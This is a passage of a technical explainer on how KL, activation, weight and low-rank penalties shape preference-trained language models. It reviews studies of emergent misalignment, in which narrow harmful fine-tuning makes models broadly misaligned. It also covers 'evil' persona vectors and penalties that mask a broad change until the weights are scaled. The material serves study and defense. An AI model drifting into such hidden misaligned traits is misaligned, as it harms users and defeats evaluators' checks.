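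This contest approximates a divergence that can't be computed directly, because hidden states have no known probability formula. The divergence equals log 4 minus the lowest loss that any discriminator can reach. If the best discriminator does no better than chance, its loss is log 4, or 1.39, and the divergence is zero. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.9 for both models' states, its loss is 0.21 and the divergence is 1.18. A real discriminator may be far from the best one, so the policy can change without penalty in any way that this discriminator fails to detect.

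To stabilize training, Jiang and colleagues also score each set of states relative to the average score of the other model's states. They use one discriminator for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. The first learns to rank the reference model's states on preferred responses highest, then the policy's states on preferred responses, then the reference model's states on rejected responses. This ranking adds information about the labels, so the result is no longer purely a measure of distance.

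Both models process only the responses in the preference data, so GANPO doesn't directly restrain the policy on the soup recipe or on a response that nobody compared. It also compares collections of states rather than individual pairs. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and the policy's states on harmful prompts have the same distribution as the reference model's states on harmless ones, and vice versa. The divergence between the two collections would be zero even though the policy had confused the two kinds of request. The penalty doesn't rule out such a complete swap, though training is unlikely to produce one.

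After one epoch on the public UltraFeedback dataset, the models had these results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with those of a baseline model. The last column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | DPO | 22.76% | 27.79% |
| Gemma2-2B | DPO with GANPO | 24.17% | 29.69% |
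| Gemma2-2B | SimPO | 30.66% | 36.03% |
| Gemma2-2B | SimPO with GANPO | 31.37% | 36.74% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 33.90% | 32.34% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO with GANPO | 35.23% | 33.87% |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 44.09% | 48.31% |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO with GANPO | 46.11% | 50.48% |

GANPO did better in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The paper's text gives the length-controlled gain over DPO on Gemma as 1.41 points, but that is the raw gain. The length-controlled gain is 1.90. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points or more. The consistency across the four comparisons is better evidence than any single gain. GANPO increased training time by about 4% to 5% for DPO. For SimPO, which doesn't otherwise need a reference model, the increase was 50% on Gemma and 34% on Llama.

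GANPO and DPO differed more clearly in the temperature tests. A higher sampling temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often. Jiang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1.5 and measured how often Gemma obeyed instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20% between temperatures 0 and 1, while GANPO's fell less. GANPO's lead in general response quality, as judged by a separate reward model, also widened at temperatures of 1 and above. The penalty therefore seems to help keep writing orderly when sampling becomes noisy, which is useful, but an orderly response could still give the wrong verdict.

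An ablation with Gemma and DPO suggests that the gain depends on which discriminator is used. The results in the table used a transformer discriminator. A simpler trained network gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.52%, and a fixed squared-error comparison gave 27.03%. Both are slightly below plain DPO's 27.79%. Penalizing distance between last-layer states therefore isn't enough to improve the model, at least at the settings used.

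Jiang and colleagues warn that GANPO may inherit flaws from its reference model. If that model is badly misaligned or organizes its hidden states poorly, the penalty may keep the policy from moving far enough away to improve. Any penalty that pulls toward a reference model carries this risk, but meaning-based penalties are especially likely to create a false sense of safety. If the reference model represents a dangerous request much like an innocent one, the penalty encourages the policy to preserve that confusion.

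### What these papers call "token-level"

Jiang and colleagues call DPO's regularization token-level, meaning that the penalty depends on output probabilities instead of hidden states, although DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses. The transport penalty of Na and colleagues is token-level in a stricter sense, since it compares two next-token distributions at each position. A developer who reads that token-level penalties ignore meaning should check which sense the paper uses, because the choice between tokens and whole responses also has large effects.

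*Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the looser sense. They train models to rewrite a user's request to an image generator, and find that DPO produces popular rewrites that stray from what the user asked for. Their loss multiplies each pair's DPO loss by exp(−αd), where d is the distance in an embedding space between the original request and the preferred rewrite. At α = 2, the DPO loss is multiplied by 0.82 when d is 0.1 and by 0.20 when d is 0.8.

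Despite its resemblance to a penalty, this weighting reduces the influence of some labels rather than penalizing the policy for moving. If each prompt has one pair and the policy is flexible enough to fit every prompt separately, the weights change how quickly training approaches the best policy, but not which policy is best. In real networks, which share parameters across prompts and train briefly, the change in speed can matter a great deal. Mohamed and colleagues report 8% to 12% higher similarity between requests and images than with DPO, and 5% to 9% higher scores from models of human preference.

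### Squared distance between activations

The third remedy is the simplest. It runs the same text through both models, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and penalizes the squared length of the difference:

L = task loss + λ · Σ ‖ h(policy) − h(reference) ‖²

The sum runs over chosen layers and all token positions. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced this penalty in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* as LDIFS, short for ℓ₂ distance in feature space. They found that training CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on one kind of image made it worse at recognizing others. LDIFS reduced this forgetting across ten image tasks without hurting performance on the new task. Preserving only the last layer's features was not effective, so they used several layers. This may partly explain why the squared-error version of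 GANPO, which used only the last layer, did not help.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for language models. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend self-harm in reply to an everyday question. The study tests which methods prevent this broad change while still letting the model learn what is in the data.

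The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They tested five kinds of defense:

- A KL penalty toward the original model, computed on next-token distributions over the training data, with a coefficient of 0.1.
- LDIFS on every fifth layer, with a coefficient of 1.0.
- Preventive steering with a persona vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for "evil", the researchers averaged the activations on responses written under an evil system prompt and subtracted the average under a helpful one. During training they added five times this vector to the activations. The harmful data then exert less pressure on the weights to move that way, and after training the researchers remove the vector.
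- Inoculation prompting, which uses a system prompt telling the model to be evil during training and drops it afterwards.
- Interleaving, which adds 5% of ordinary chat data to the training set. An improved version selects examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the original model does, and leaves out refusals.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. These are averages over the four datasets, in percent of answers, calculated from the study's results:

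| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the trained area | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, selected data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

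The KL penalty nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but it also cut the narrow learning almost in half. Harmful answers in the trained area serve here as a measure of whether the model can still learn from its data, since a company that sells fine-tuning doesn't want to block its customers' legitimate changes. Whether blocking is good depends on whether the labels are right. The results on the medical dataset show the trade-off:

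| KL coefficient | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

No coefficient in this table prevents broad misalignment while leaving narrow misalignment intact. A coefficient of 0.03 came close on the code dataset, cutting broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% while narrow misalignment stayed at 50%.

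LDIFS had almost no effect at any of the five coefficients tried, from 0.01 to 1.0. It didn't slow the narrow learning either, so the penalty was probably too weak to restrain anything. Kaczér and colleagues don't report higher coefficients, so their results don't show that activation penalties are useless. A fair test would raise the coefficient until the model started to learn less.

### Effects on harmless tasks

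Kaczér and colleagues also trained models on harmless tasks. One task was to simplify arithmetic expressions whose operators had new meanings, for example with plus and times exchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38% on the three redefined versions, LDIFS scored 29% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty scored 0% or 1%. The original model assigns almost all its probability to answers that use the usual meanings, so the right answers start with tiny probabilities, which the KL penalty makes hardest to raise.

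A more realistic task gave the opposite result. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 45% with the KL penalty and 42% without it. The persona vector raised the score to 49%, a gain that held across five seeds. The researchers suggest that the vector may have prevented overfitting. So a KL penalty doesn't have to interfere with learning something new, as long as the new answers don't contradict answers to which the reference model gives high probability.

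Nearly all of this was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. The exception was a small reinforcement learning experiment, in which a 3-billion-parameter model practiced grade-school mathematics over three seeds:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 66% |
| No penalty | 91% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 88% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 78% |
| KL penalty, β = 1.0 | 61% |
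| Persona vector, strength 1 | 66% |
| Persona vector, strength 5 | 38% |
| Inoculation prompt | 91% |
| 5% interleaved chat data | 91% |

A moderate KL penalty slowed learning a little, while steering with the evil vector stopped learning or made the model worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers while the vector distorts its activations, which probably explains the difference from supervised training. The persona vector's success in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in RLHF.

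At 32 billion parameters, the KL penalty again reduced broad misalignment, from 41% to 6% on the legal dataset and from 35% to 3% on the medical one. The persona vector reduced it further, to 0.6% and 0.4%, but also nearly prevented the narrow learning, with medical misalignment falling from 64% to 3%. Most figures come from single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between LDIFS and the KL penalty is far too large to be noise.

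The KL penalty was applied only to the fine-tuning data, yet it largely preserved the model's behavior on unrelated questions. The shared weights must have provided this protection, since they changed less when the penalty limited learning of the harmful answers. The question of why the broad change is so easy to learn is also about those weights.

### Short moves along a trait direction

A squared distance weights every direction in activation space equally. Suppose a change of style moves an activation by 10 units in directions that don't affect conduct, and a change of character moves it by 3 units along the "evil" direction. The penalties are proportional to 100 and 9, so the change of style is penalized about eleven times as heavily. This is a more serious form of the antonym problem, because a small shift along one direction can alter what a model does on many prompts.

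Halving a shift in activations quarters its squared penalty, so a slight drift along a trait direction adds almost nothing. KL has a similar weakness near the reference model, but it measures changes in the model's outputs. If a small shift in activations turns refusals into compliance, the output probabilities change a lot, and the KL on those prompts rises. An activation penalty at an early layer would barely increase, because the difference can be small there and amplified by later layers.

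The natural fix is to measure movement along the directions that matter. Lambert describes how developers can automatically derive a persona vector from a written description of a trait, then monitor a model's position along it before the model generates any tokens. They can also flag training examples whose activations differ from the original model's along that direction, including some that ordinary content filters miss. A developer could also add a penalty on the squared movement along the vector. If that movement were weighted 20 times as heavily as any other, the change of character above would have a penalty of 180, compared with 100 for the change of style.

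Kaczér and colleagues did not test such a penalty. It would protect only the traits that someone had thought to extract vectors for, and the policy might still learn the same behavior through changes in activations that those vectors don't capture. A cautious developer would keep a KL penalty on the outputs, log movement along a few trait vectors as a separate check, and read the model's answers when one measure shows a large change and the other does not.

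## The prior that comes from the weights and the optimizer

Setting β to zero removes the explicit penalty, but training still starts from the reference model's weights and takes a limited number of steps. It can easily reach policies that need only a small change in the weights, but may not reach others that fit the labels equally well.

The loss on the ten forged-prescription pairs depends only on a + b, where a and b are the points of implicit reward for refusing and for saying "sorry". Suppose one weight controls each feature and both weights start at 0, so that a = s₁w₁ and b = s₂w₂, where s₁ and s₂ measure how strongly the network's activations already represent refusing and apologizing. The gradient always points in the direction (s₁, s₂), so the weights grow in that ratio and the points grow in the ratio s₁² to s₂². If the activations represent "sorry" three times as strongly as refusing,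 a gap of 3 points is split into 2.7 for "sorry" and 0.3 for refusing.

This is the smallest squared change in the weights, 0.9, that produces a gap of 3. Rewarding only "sorry" would take a squared change of 1, and rewarding only refusals would take 9. The result holds only approximately in a real network, because the direction of the gradient changes during training, but training still favors features that the network already represents strongly.

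### From squared weight change to KL

A developer can make this preference explicit by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. If we interpret the penalty as a prior, as we did earlier, it is a Gaussian centered on θ₀ with variance 1/λ for each weight.

Stopping early has a similar effect. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, taking t steps limits how far the weights move about as much as a penalty with λ = 1/(ηt), at least in directions where the loss curves only slightly. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 correspond to λ = 10, and two thousand to λ = 5. These values don't apply exactly to most language model training, which uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight.

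The Gaussian prior treats every weight alike, although some weights barely affect the output and others change it a great deal. Fisher information corrects for this. Let K(θ) be the KL divergence from the starting policy to the policy with weights θ. It is zero at θ₀, which is its minimum, so its slope there is zero too. The first term that matters for a small change Δ = θ − θ₀ is therefore quadratic:

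K(θ) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ, where F = E[ g gᵀ ] and g is the gradient of log π(y | x) at θ₀

The average runs over prompts and the starting model's responses. F appears because the second derivative of −log π(y) is g gᵀ minus π″(y)/π(y), and the last term averages to zero. Its average over the starting model's responses is the sum of π″(y), which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expansion. Forward and reverse KL agree to second order, so a squared penalty weighted by F is a local version of either.

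If the only weight is the log-odds of refusing, F is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. The approximation then gives:

| Change in probability | Fisher approximation | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.42 | 4.50 |

The approximation is too low by a factor of ten for the last change, which makes a rare behavior almost universal. A developer who replaces a KL penalty with a Fisher-weighted one therefore loses most of the resistance to such changes. F is also an average over particular prompts, so a direction in weight space that changes only the answers to other prompts has no Fisher penalty.

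### What low-rank adapters exclude

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which weight changes are possible. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the new matrix is W₀ + AB. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has about 330,000 trainable numbers instead of 26 million. The implied prior gives zero probability to any change to that matrix with rank above 32.

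A rank-32 adapter responds to at most 32 directions in its input and writes to at most 32 in its output. This rules out thousands of independent corrections for different topics but still allows one large shift in the model's character, which may need only a single direction.

LoRA usually makes a model forget less, but also learn somewhat less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Over five repetitions, full fine-tuning lost 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks and LoRA lost 0.6, but full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), higher-rank adapters forgot more, and adding a regularizer reduced forgetting while the model learned about as well as without it.

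Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that LoRA updates concentrate on far fewer directions than the configured rank allows. Averaged over runs, a small penalty that spread the updates more evenly improved predictions of Wikipedia text at every tested rank of 16 or more. So a higher rank doesn't have to mean more forgetting if training spreads updates across the available directions.

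These studies measured skills. For values, a low rank can be the riskier choice, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code. Over four training seeds, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers to general questions 3.4% of the time after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Single runs at different ranks gave these results:

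| LoRA rank | Misaligned on general questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank (LoRA) update has too little capacity to learn a dedicated way to write insecure code, so training strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already represents. The LoRA updates were concentrated along their persona direction at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But the concentration didn't appear along a persona vector that they built independently. Limiting the size of the full fine-tuning update with a squared penalty left broad misalignment near zero, so the update's structure seems to matter more than its size.

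The result is also narrow. One of the four LoRA seeds showed almost no broad misalignment, and in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models the rate was about 2% or less at every rank. The high-rank adapters fit the training data better than the low-rank ones, so rank wasn't the only difference between them. When the training data contained openly harmful medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of broad misalignment was 25% with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning.

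### RL's Razor

The source of the training responses also affects which solution the optimizer finds. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The supervised runs trained the models on correct answers from another source.

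One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and older skills. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on older benchmarks hardly moved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

To look for the cause, they built a small network that classified images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies were perfect. They then fitted a curve to predict forgetting on the clothing images from each of several measures of change:

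| Measure of change | Variance in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted squared weight change | 0.58 |
| Squared activation change | 0.55 |
| Absolute weight change | 0.34 |

In the language models, forward KL explained 71%. The Fisher-weighted measure failed even though it used inputs from the old task, probably because the changes were too large for the quadratic approximation.

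Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because its updates are sparse, meaning that they change fewer weights. They traced the sparsity to bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that small updates can leave a weight unchanged. Training in a more precise format gave the same performance without the sparsity. The updates also had full rank under every algorithm, so a low-rank constraint like that of a low-rank adapter doesn't explain the reduced forgetting either.

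Their own explanation is that training on the policy's own responses, called on-policy training, favors solutions close to the original policy. Suppose a model answers a sum with "4" 30% of the time, with "four" 10% of the time and wrongly otherwise. Keeping only correct samples gives "4" 75% of the time and "four" 25%, with a reverse KL from the original policy of 0.92 nats, the smallest of any policy that is always correct. If the supervised labels always use "four", fitting them exactly gives 2.30 nats. Both policies are always correct, but the second also moves probability from "4" to "four", which is an equally good answer.

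Policy gradient training repeats this reweighting in small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to whichever correct policy has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, if rewards are 0 or 1 and the set of possible policies has a convenient geometric form. The set of policies a neural network can represent generally doesn't have that form. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL, which is infinite for any policy that never gives an answer the starting model sometimes gives.

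Two experiments support the explanation more directly. In the small network, supervised training on labels chosen to stay close to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, an on-policy method that used only correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which trained on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Where the responses came from therefore mattered more than whether training also made bad ones less likely.

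### Later support and objections

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that on-policy data reduces forgetting. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 11.1 points and lost an average of 38.5 on other tasks, two of which tested safety. GRPO gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also forgot much less when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. But KL from the starting model didn't always predict forgetting in these experiments.

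*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show why imitating new data alone can erase old behavior. Suppose a policy gives probability w to an old kind of response and 1 − w to a new kind, with no overlap. Its loss on the new data contains the term log[1/(1 − w)], which is lowest at w = 0, even if the policy had learned the old behavior perfectly. This loss is a forward KL from the new data, so it has the opposite effect to a forward KL penalty toward the reference model. Reverse KL avoids the collapse in their model, but its target distribution is assumed to include the old behavior.

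The strongest challenge comes from longer sequences of tasks. Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five visual reasoning tasks in turn, and found that reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning but still forgot a lot. Between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence, accuracy fell by an average of 22 points with supervised fine-tuning, compared with 11 and 14 with the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and GSPO. A KL penalty on the current task cut GRPO's drop to about 7 points, though it didn't reliably raise final accuracy in models of other sizes.

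Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task can't guarantee retention, because forgetting happens on old prompts. They prove that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H · K / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens and K is the average forward KL per token on the old task. With B = 1, H = 200 and K = 0.0001, the fall is at most 0.1. No such limit follows from KL on the new task unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

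One method for training on successive tasks needs no prompts from the earlier ones. It finds the weights that moved most during those tasks and penalizes the absolute size of their later changes. This penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero change favors leaving most of these weights where they are. Final accuracy averaged 67.3%, compared with 57.4% for a squared penalty on the same weights and 56.2% for an absolute penalty on randomly chosen ones.

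A fixed reference model also can't protect skills it never had. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a KL penalty worked well in coding, where the starting model could already solve most problems. In mathematics, the penalty held back learning and preserved newly acquired solutions less well than continued training on earlier successes did. The same limit would apply to a refusal or warning that a model learned during preference training.

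### Why broad misalignment can be the easier solution

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) examined why harmful training data in one area can change a model's general character. They had GPT-4o write harmless questions about a topic such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Other datasets covered topics such as extreme sports. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the wrong answers, then asked the models eight open-ended questions on other subjects. Every model they tested became broadly misaligned.

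In an early round of the experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other areas didn't confine the bad behavior to medical questions. Broad misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was harmful. When there was enough good advice to eliminate it, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

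A KL penalty did separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples for other areas, such as finance. While training on the bad medical advice, they penalized the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the rewritten texts. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network could therefore represent a narrow solution, but ordinary training didn't find it.

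They compared the two solutions as a rank-1 adapter, as a rank-32 adapter and as a single vector added to the activations:

- For efficiency, they rescaled each trained change to different sizes and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution had the lower loss even when each was at its best size, and its best size was usually smaller.
- For stability, they replaced part of each change x with noise y at right angles to it, using √(1 − ε²)x + εy. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level ε.
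- On ordinary pretraining text, a general change of a given size altered the model's predictions more than a narrow one.

When researchers removed the KL penalty from a narrowly misaligned model and continued training, it became broadly misaligned again. A weak penalty could also hide the broad change without preventing it, as some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the trained weight change. Models trained with a stronger penalty passed this test.

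The general solution fits the medical data better, which is surprising because that data rewards nothing outside medicine. One conjecture is that a narrow solution has to recognize medical questions and sometimes fails to. Suppose the general model gives each training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model that gives 0.55 on 98% of examples but 0.0001 on the other 2% does better on most examples but has a higher loss, 0.77. However, language models recognize medical questions very well, which weakens this conjecture.

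### How weights and outputs rank the two changes

An invented example shows how the two kinds of penalty can disagree. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time in each of ten equally common subjects. Moving its weights one unit in a shared direction raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 1 in every subject. Moving them one unit in a medical direction raises the log-odds by 0.5, and only for medicine. To raise the medical log-odds by 4, which makes 36% of medical answers harmful, the penalties are:

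| Change | Squared weight change | Average KL over ten subjects, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in every subject | 16 | 0.99 |
| Harmful in medicine only | 64 | 0.10 |

The weight penalty favors the broad change by a factor of four, and the output penalty favors the narrow one by a factor of ten. Gradient descent with no explicit penalty would use both directions, but mostly the shared one, and 20% of the model's answers on the other nine subjects would end up harmful. So a developer who relies on a short training run or a small learning rate to preserve the model's values may be favoring a broad change of character.

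In this example, a KL penalty on medical prompts alone would be the same for both changes, so the choice of prompts matters a lot. In the real models, however, the general solution had about twice the KL of the narrow one on medical questions too. That may help explain why Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty reduced broad misalignment even though they applied it only to the harmful training data.

Training doesn't always find the broad solution, as the full fine-tuning runs on insecure code showed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment from narrow training is also sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but much of that effect came from differences in response length and disappeared when the lengths matched. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't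 tested whether the measures can predict how a new model will generalize.

### Which results carry over to preference training

The comparisons of low-rank adapters and the experiments on narrow misalignment all used supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* and the studies that followed it included reinforcement learning, but the rewards were for verifiably correct answers, not from a reward model trained on human choices. The derivations about weights and Fisher information apply to any loss. The finding that a broad change has a lower loss than a narrow one may not carry over to preference optimization, because it depends on the data and the objective.

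*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also reports emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. In *RL's Razor*, models trained with SimPO, a preference loss, on fixed responses from other models forgot about as much as models trained by imitation, so DPO may have the same problem. RLHF samples from the current policy, so it should benefit from the bias toward nearby solutions, but that bias doesn't correct a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong behavior.

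In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared preference losses using LoRA and harmless task data. After 400,000 to 800,000 training tokens, models trained by imitation or DPO agreed more often with statements that express narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy. Models trained with ORPO or a KL penalty showed no significant change. But the KL penalty didn't help on every measure. Across training lengths on a mathematics dataset, jailbreak prompts succeeded on average 11.5% of the time against the KL-trained models and 8.5% against those trained by imitation.

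The formulas in that paper also leave some doubt about what the code did. The DPO loss omits the reference model, and the KL term has a minus sign that would reward divergence. If the code matches the printed DPO loss, the drift is stronger evidence about losses without a reference model than about standard DPO.

The scaling test from the medical experiments needs no further training, so a developer can try it on a preference-trained model. The developer multiplies the difference between the trained and reference weights by 1.5 or 2, then asks the scaled model questions far from the preference data. If a new trait appears while the answers are still coherent, training may have strengthened that trait, but not yet enough for it to show at normal scale.

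## Choosing the reference model and the prompts it is compared on

The prior implied by an output penalty also depends on which model the policy is compared with and on which prompts. Many developers don't choose either deliberately. They freeze a copy of the model they are about to train and reuse the prompts from the preference data.

### Base model or fine-tuned model

A base model has only learned to continue text, so its reply to a request may be another question, a forum argument or an advertisement. Imitation training makes most of these continuations unlikely. Suppose the base model refuses to forge a prescription 2% of the time, while the imitation-trained model refuses 20% of the time. Raising refusals to 99% requires a reverse KL of at least 3.8 nats from the base model, or at least 1.5 nats from the imitation-trained one. The base model also assigns more probability to strange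 continuations than the imitation-trained model does, so training on a faulty reward can make them common at a smaller penalty.

DPO is sensitive to this choice. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) varied the reference model for DPO and for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Measure | Reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved within five tries | Base model | 0.24% | 13.8% |
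| Programming problems solved within five tries | Fine-tuned, closer to the preference data | 12.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety rate | Fine-tuned on general instructions | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| Safety rate | Fine-tuned, closer to the preference data | 71.8% | 99.6% |

The paper attributes DPO's weaker results to a mismatch between the reference model and the responses in the data. PPO trains on its own responses, so it depends less on how well the two match. If each policy also started from its reference model, as is usual, the experiment can't separate the reference model's effect as a prior from its effect as a starting point.

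Even a suitable reference model needs the right β. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, using a copy of each model from before training as its reference. The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the usual 0.1. At 0.005, one model got worse and the other produced degenerate text.

They also tried a reference that ignores the question, using the fine-tuned model's probability for each response without the prompt. With the best β for each, this scored 13.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.3 for ordinary DPO. Such a reference can still penalize broken language, but it gives a refusal the same probability whether the prompt asks for help with forgery or for a soup recipe.

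### Borrowing a stronger model

The reference model doesn't have to be the model in training. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger ones and got these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, again with the best β for each:

| Reference model | Policy started from Mistral 7B | Policy started from Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| The starting model | 16.3% | 10.5% |
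| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.4% | 11.2% |

Each policy did best with a stronger reference model from its own family (Tulu 2 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2). Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model has to be similar to the policy to help, but they tested only two starting models, which is little evidence for a general rule. Relatedness may also matter less than prior alignment. In a preliminary test in *sDPO* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter reference model that had already gone through preference training gave better results than a more capable 70-billion-parameter one.

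A borrowed reference changes how much DPO learns from each pair. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-DPO* that a pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−βh), no longer has to start at 0.5. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.88 if the reference model favors the labelers' choice by 20 nats more than the policy does, and 0.12 if it favors that choice by 20 nats less. DPO therefore learns about seven times as fast from labels that the reference model agrees with. A borrowed model that tends to flatter users would slow learning from labels that penalize flattery.

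Pan and colleagues use this effect deliberately. They train a model on the preference data, then train the original model on the same data with the first trained model as the reference. This raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points on average. Two complete rounds at the same β have the same optimum as one round at β/2, by the exponential-tilt formula. However, they tuned β for every method, so a weaker penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The method can also reinforce a mistake. If the model learned the rule "use the word sorry" in the first round, the second round gives extra weight to the pairs that fit that rule.

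In another experiment, the choice of reference model hardly mattered. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with seven different references, the largest with 14 billion. They conclude that a reference model is mainly a check on grammatical coherence. They compare it to ridge regression, which pulls coefficients toward zero even though no one expects their true values to be zero.

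But they measured only whether the policy ranked held-out pairs correctly after one pass through 5,000 examples. Two policies can rank the same pairs correctly and still write very different responses, as the three-response example for DPO showed. So the result gives little reason to choose a reference model carelessly when it is supposed to preserve refusals or warnings.

### Updating the reference during training

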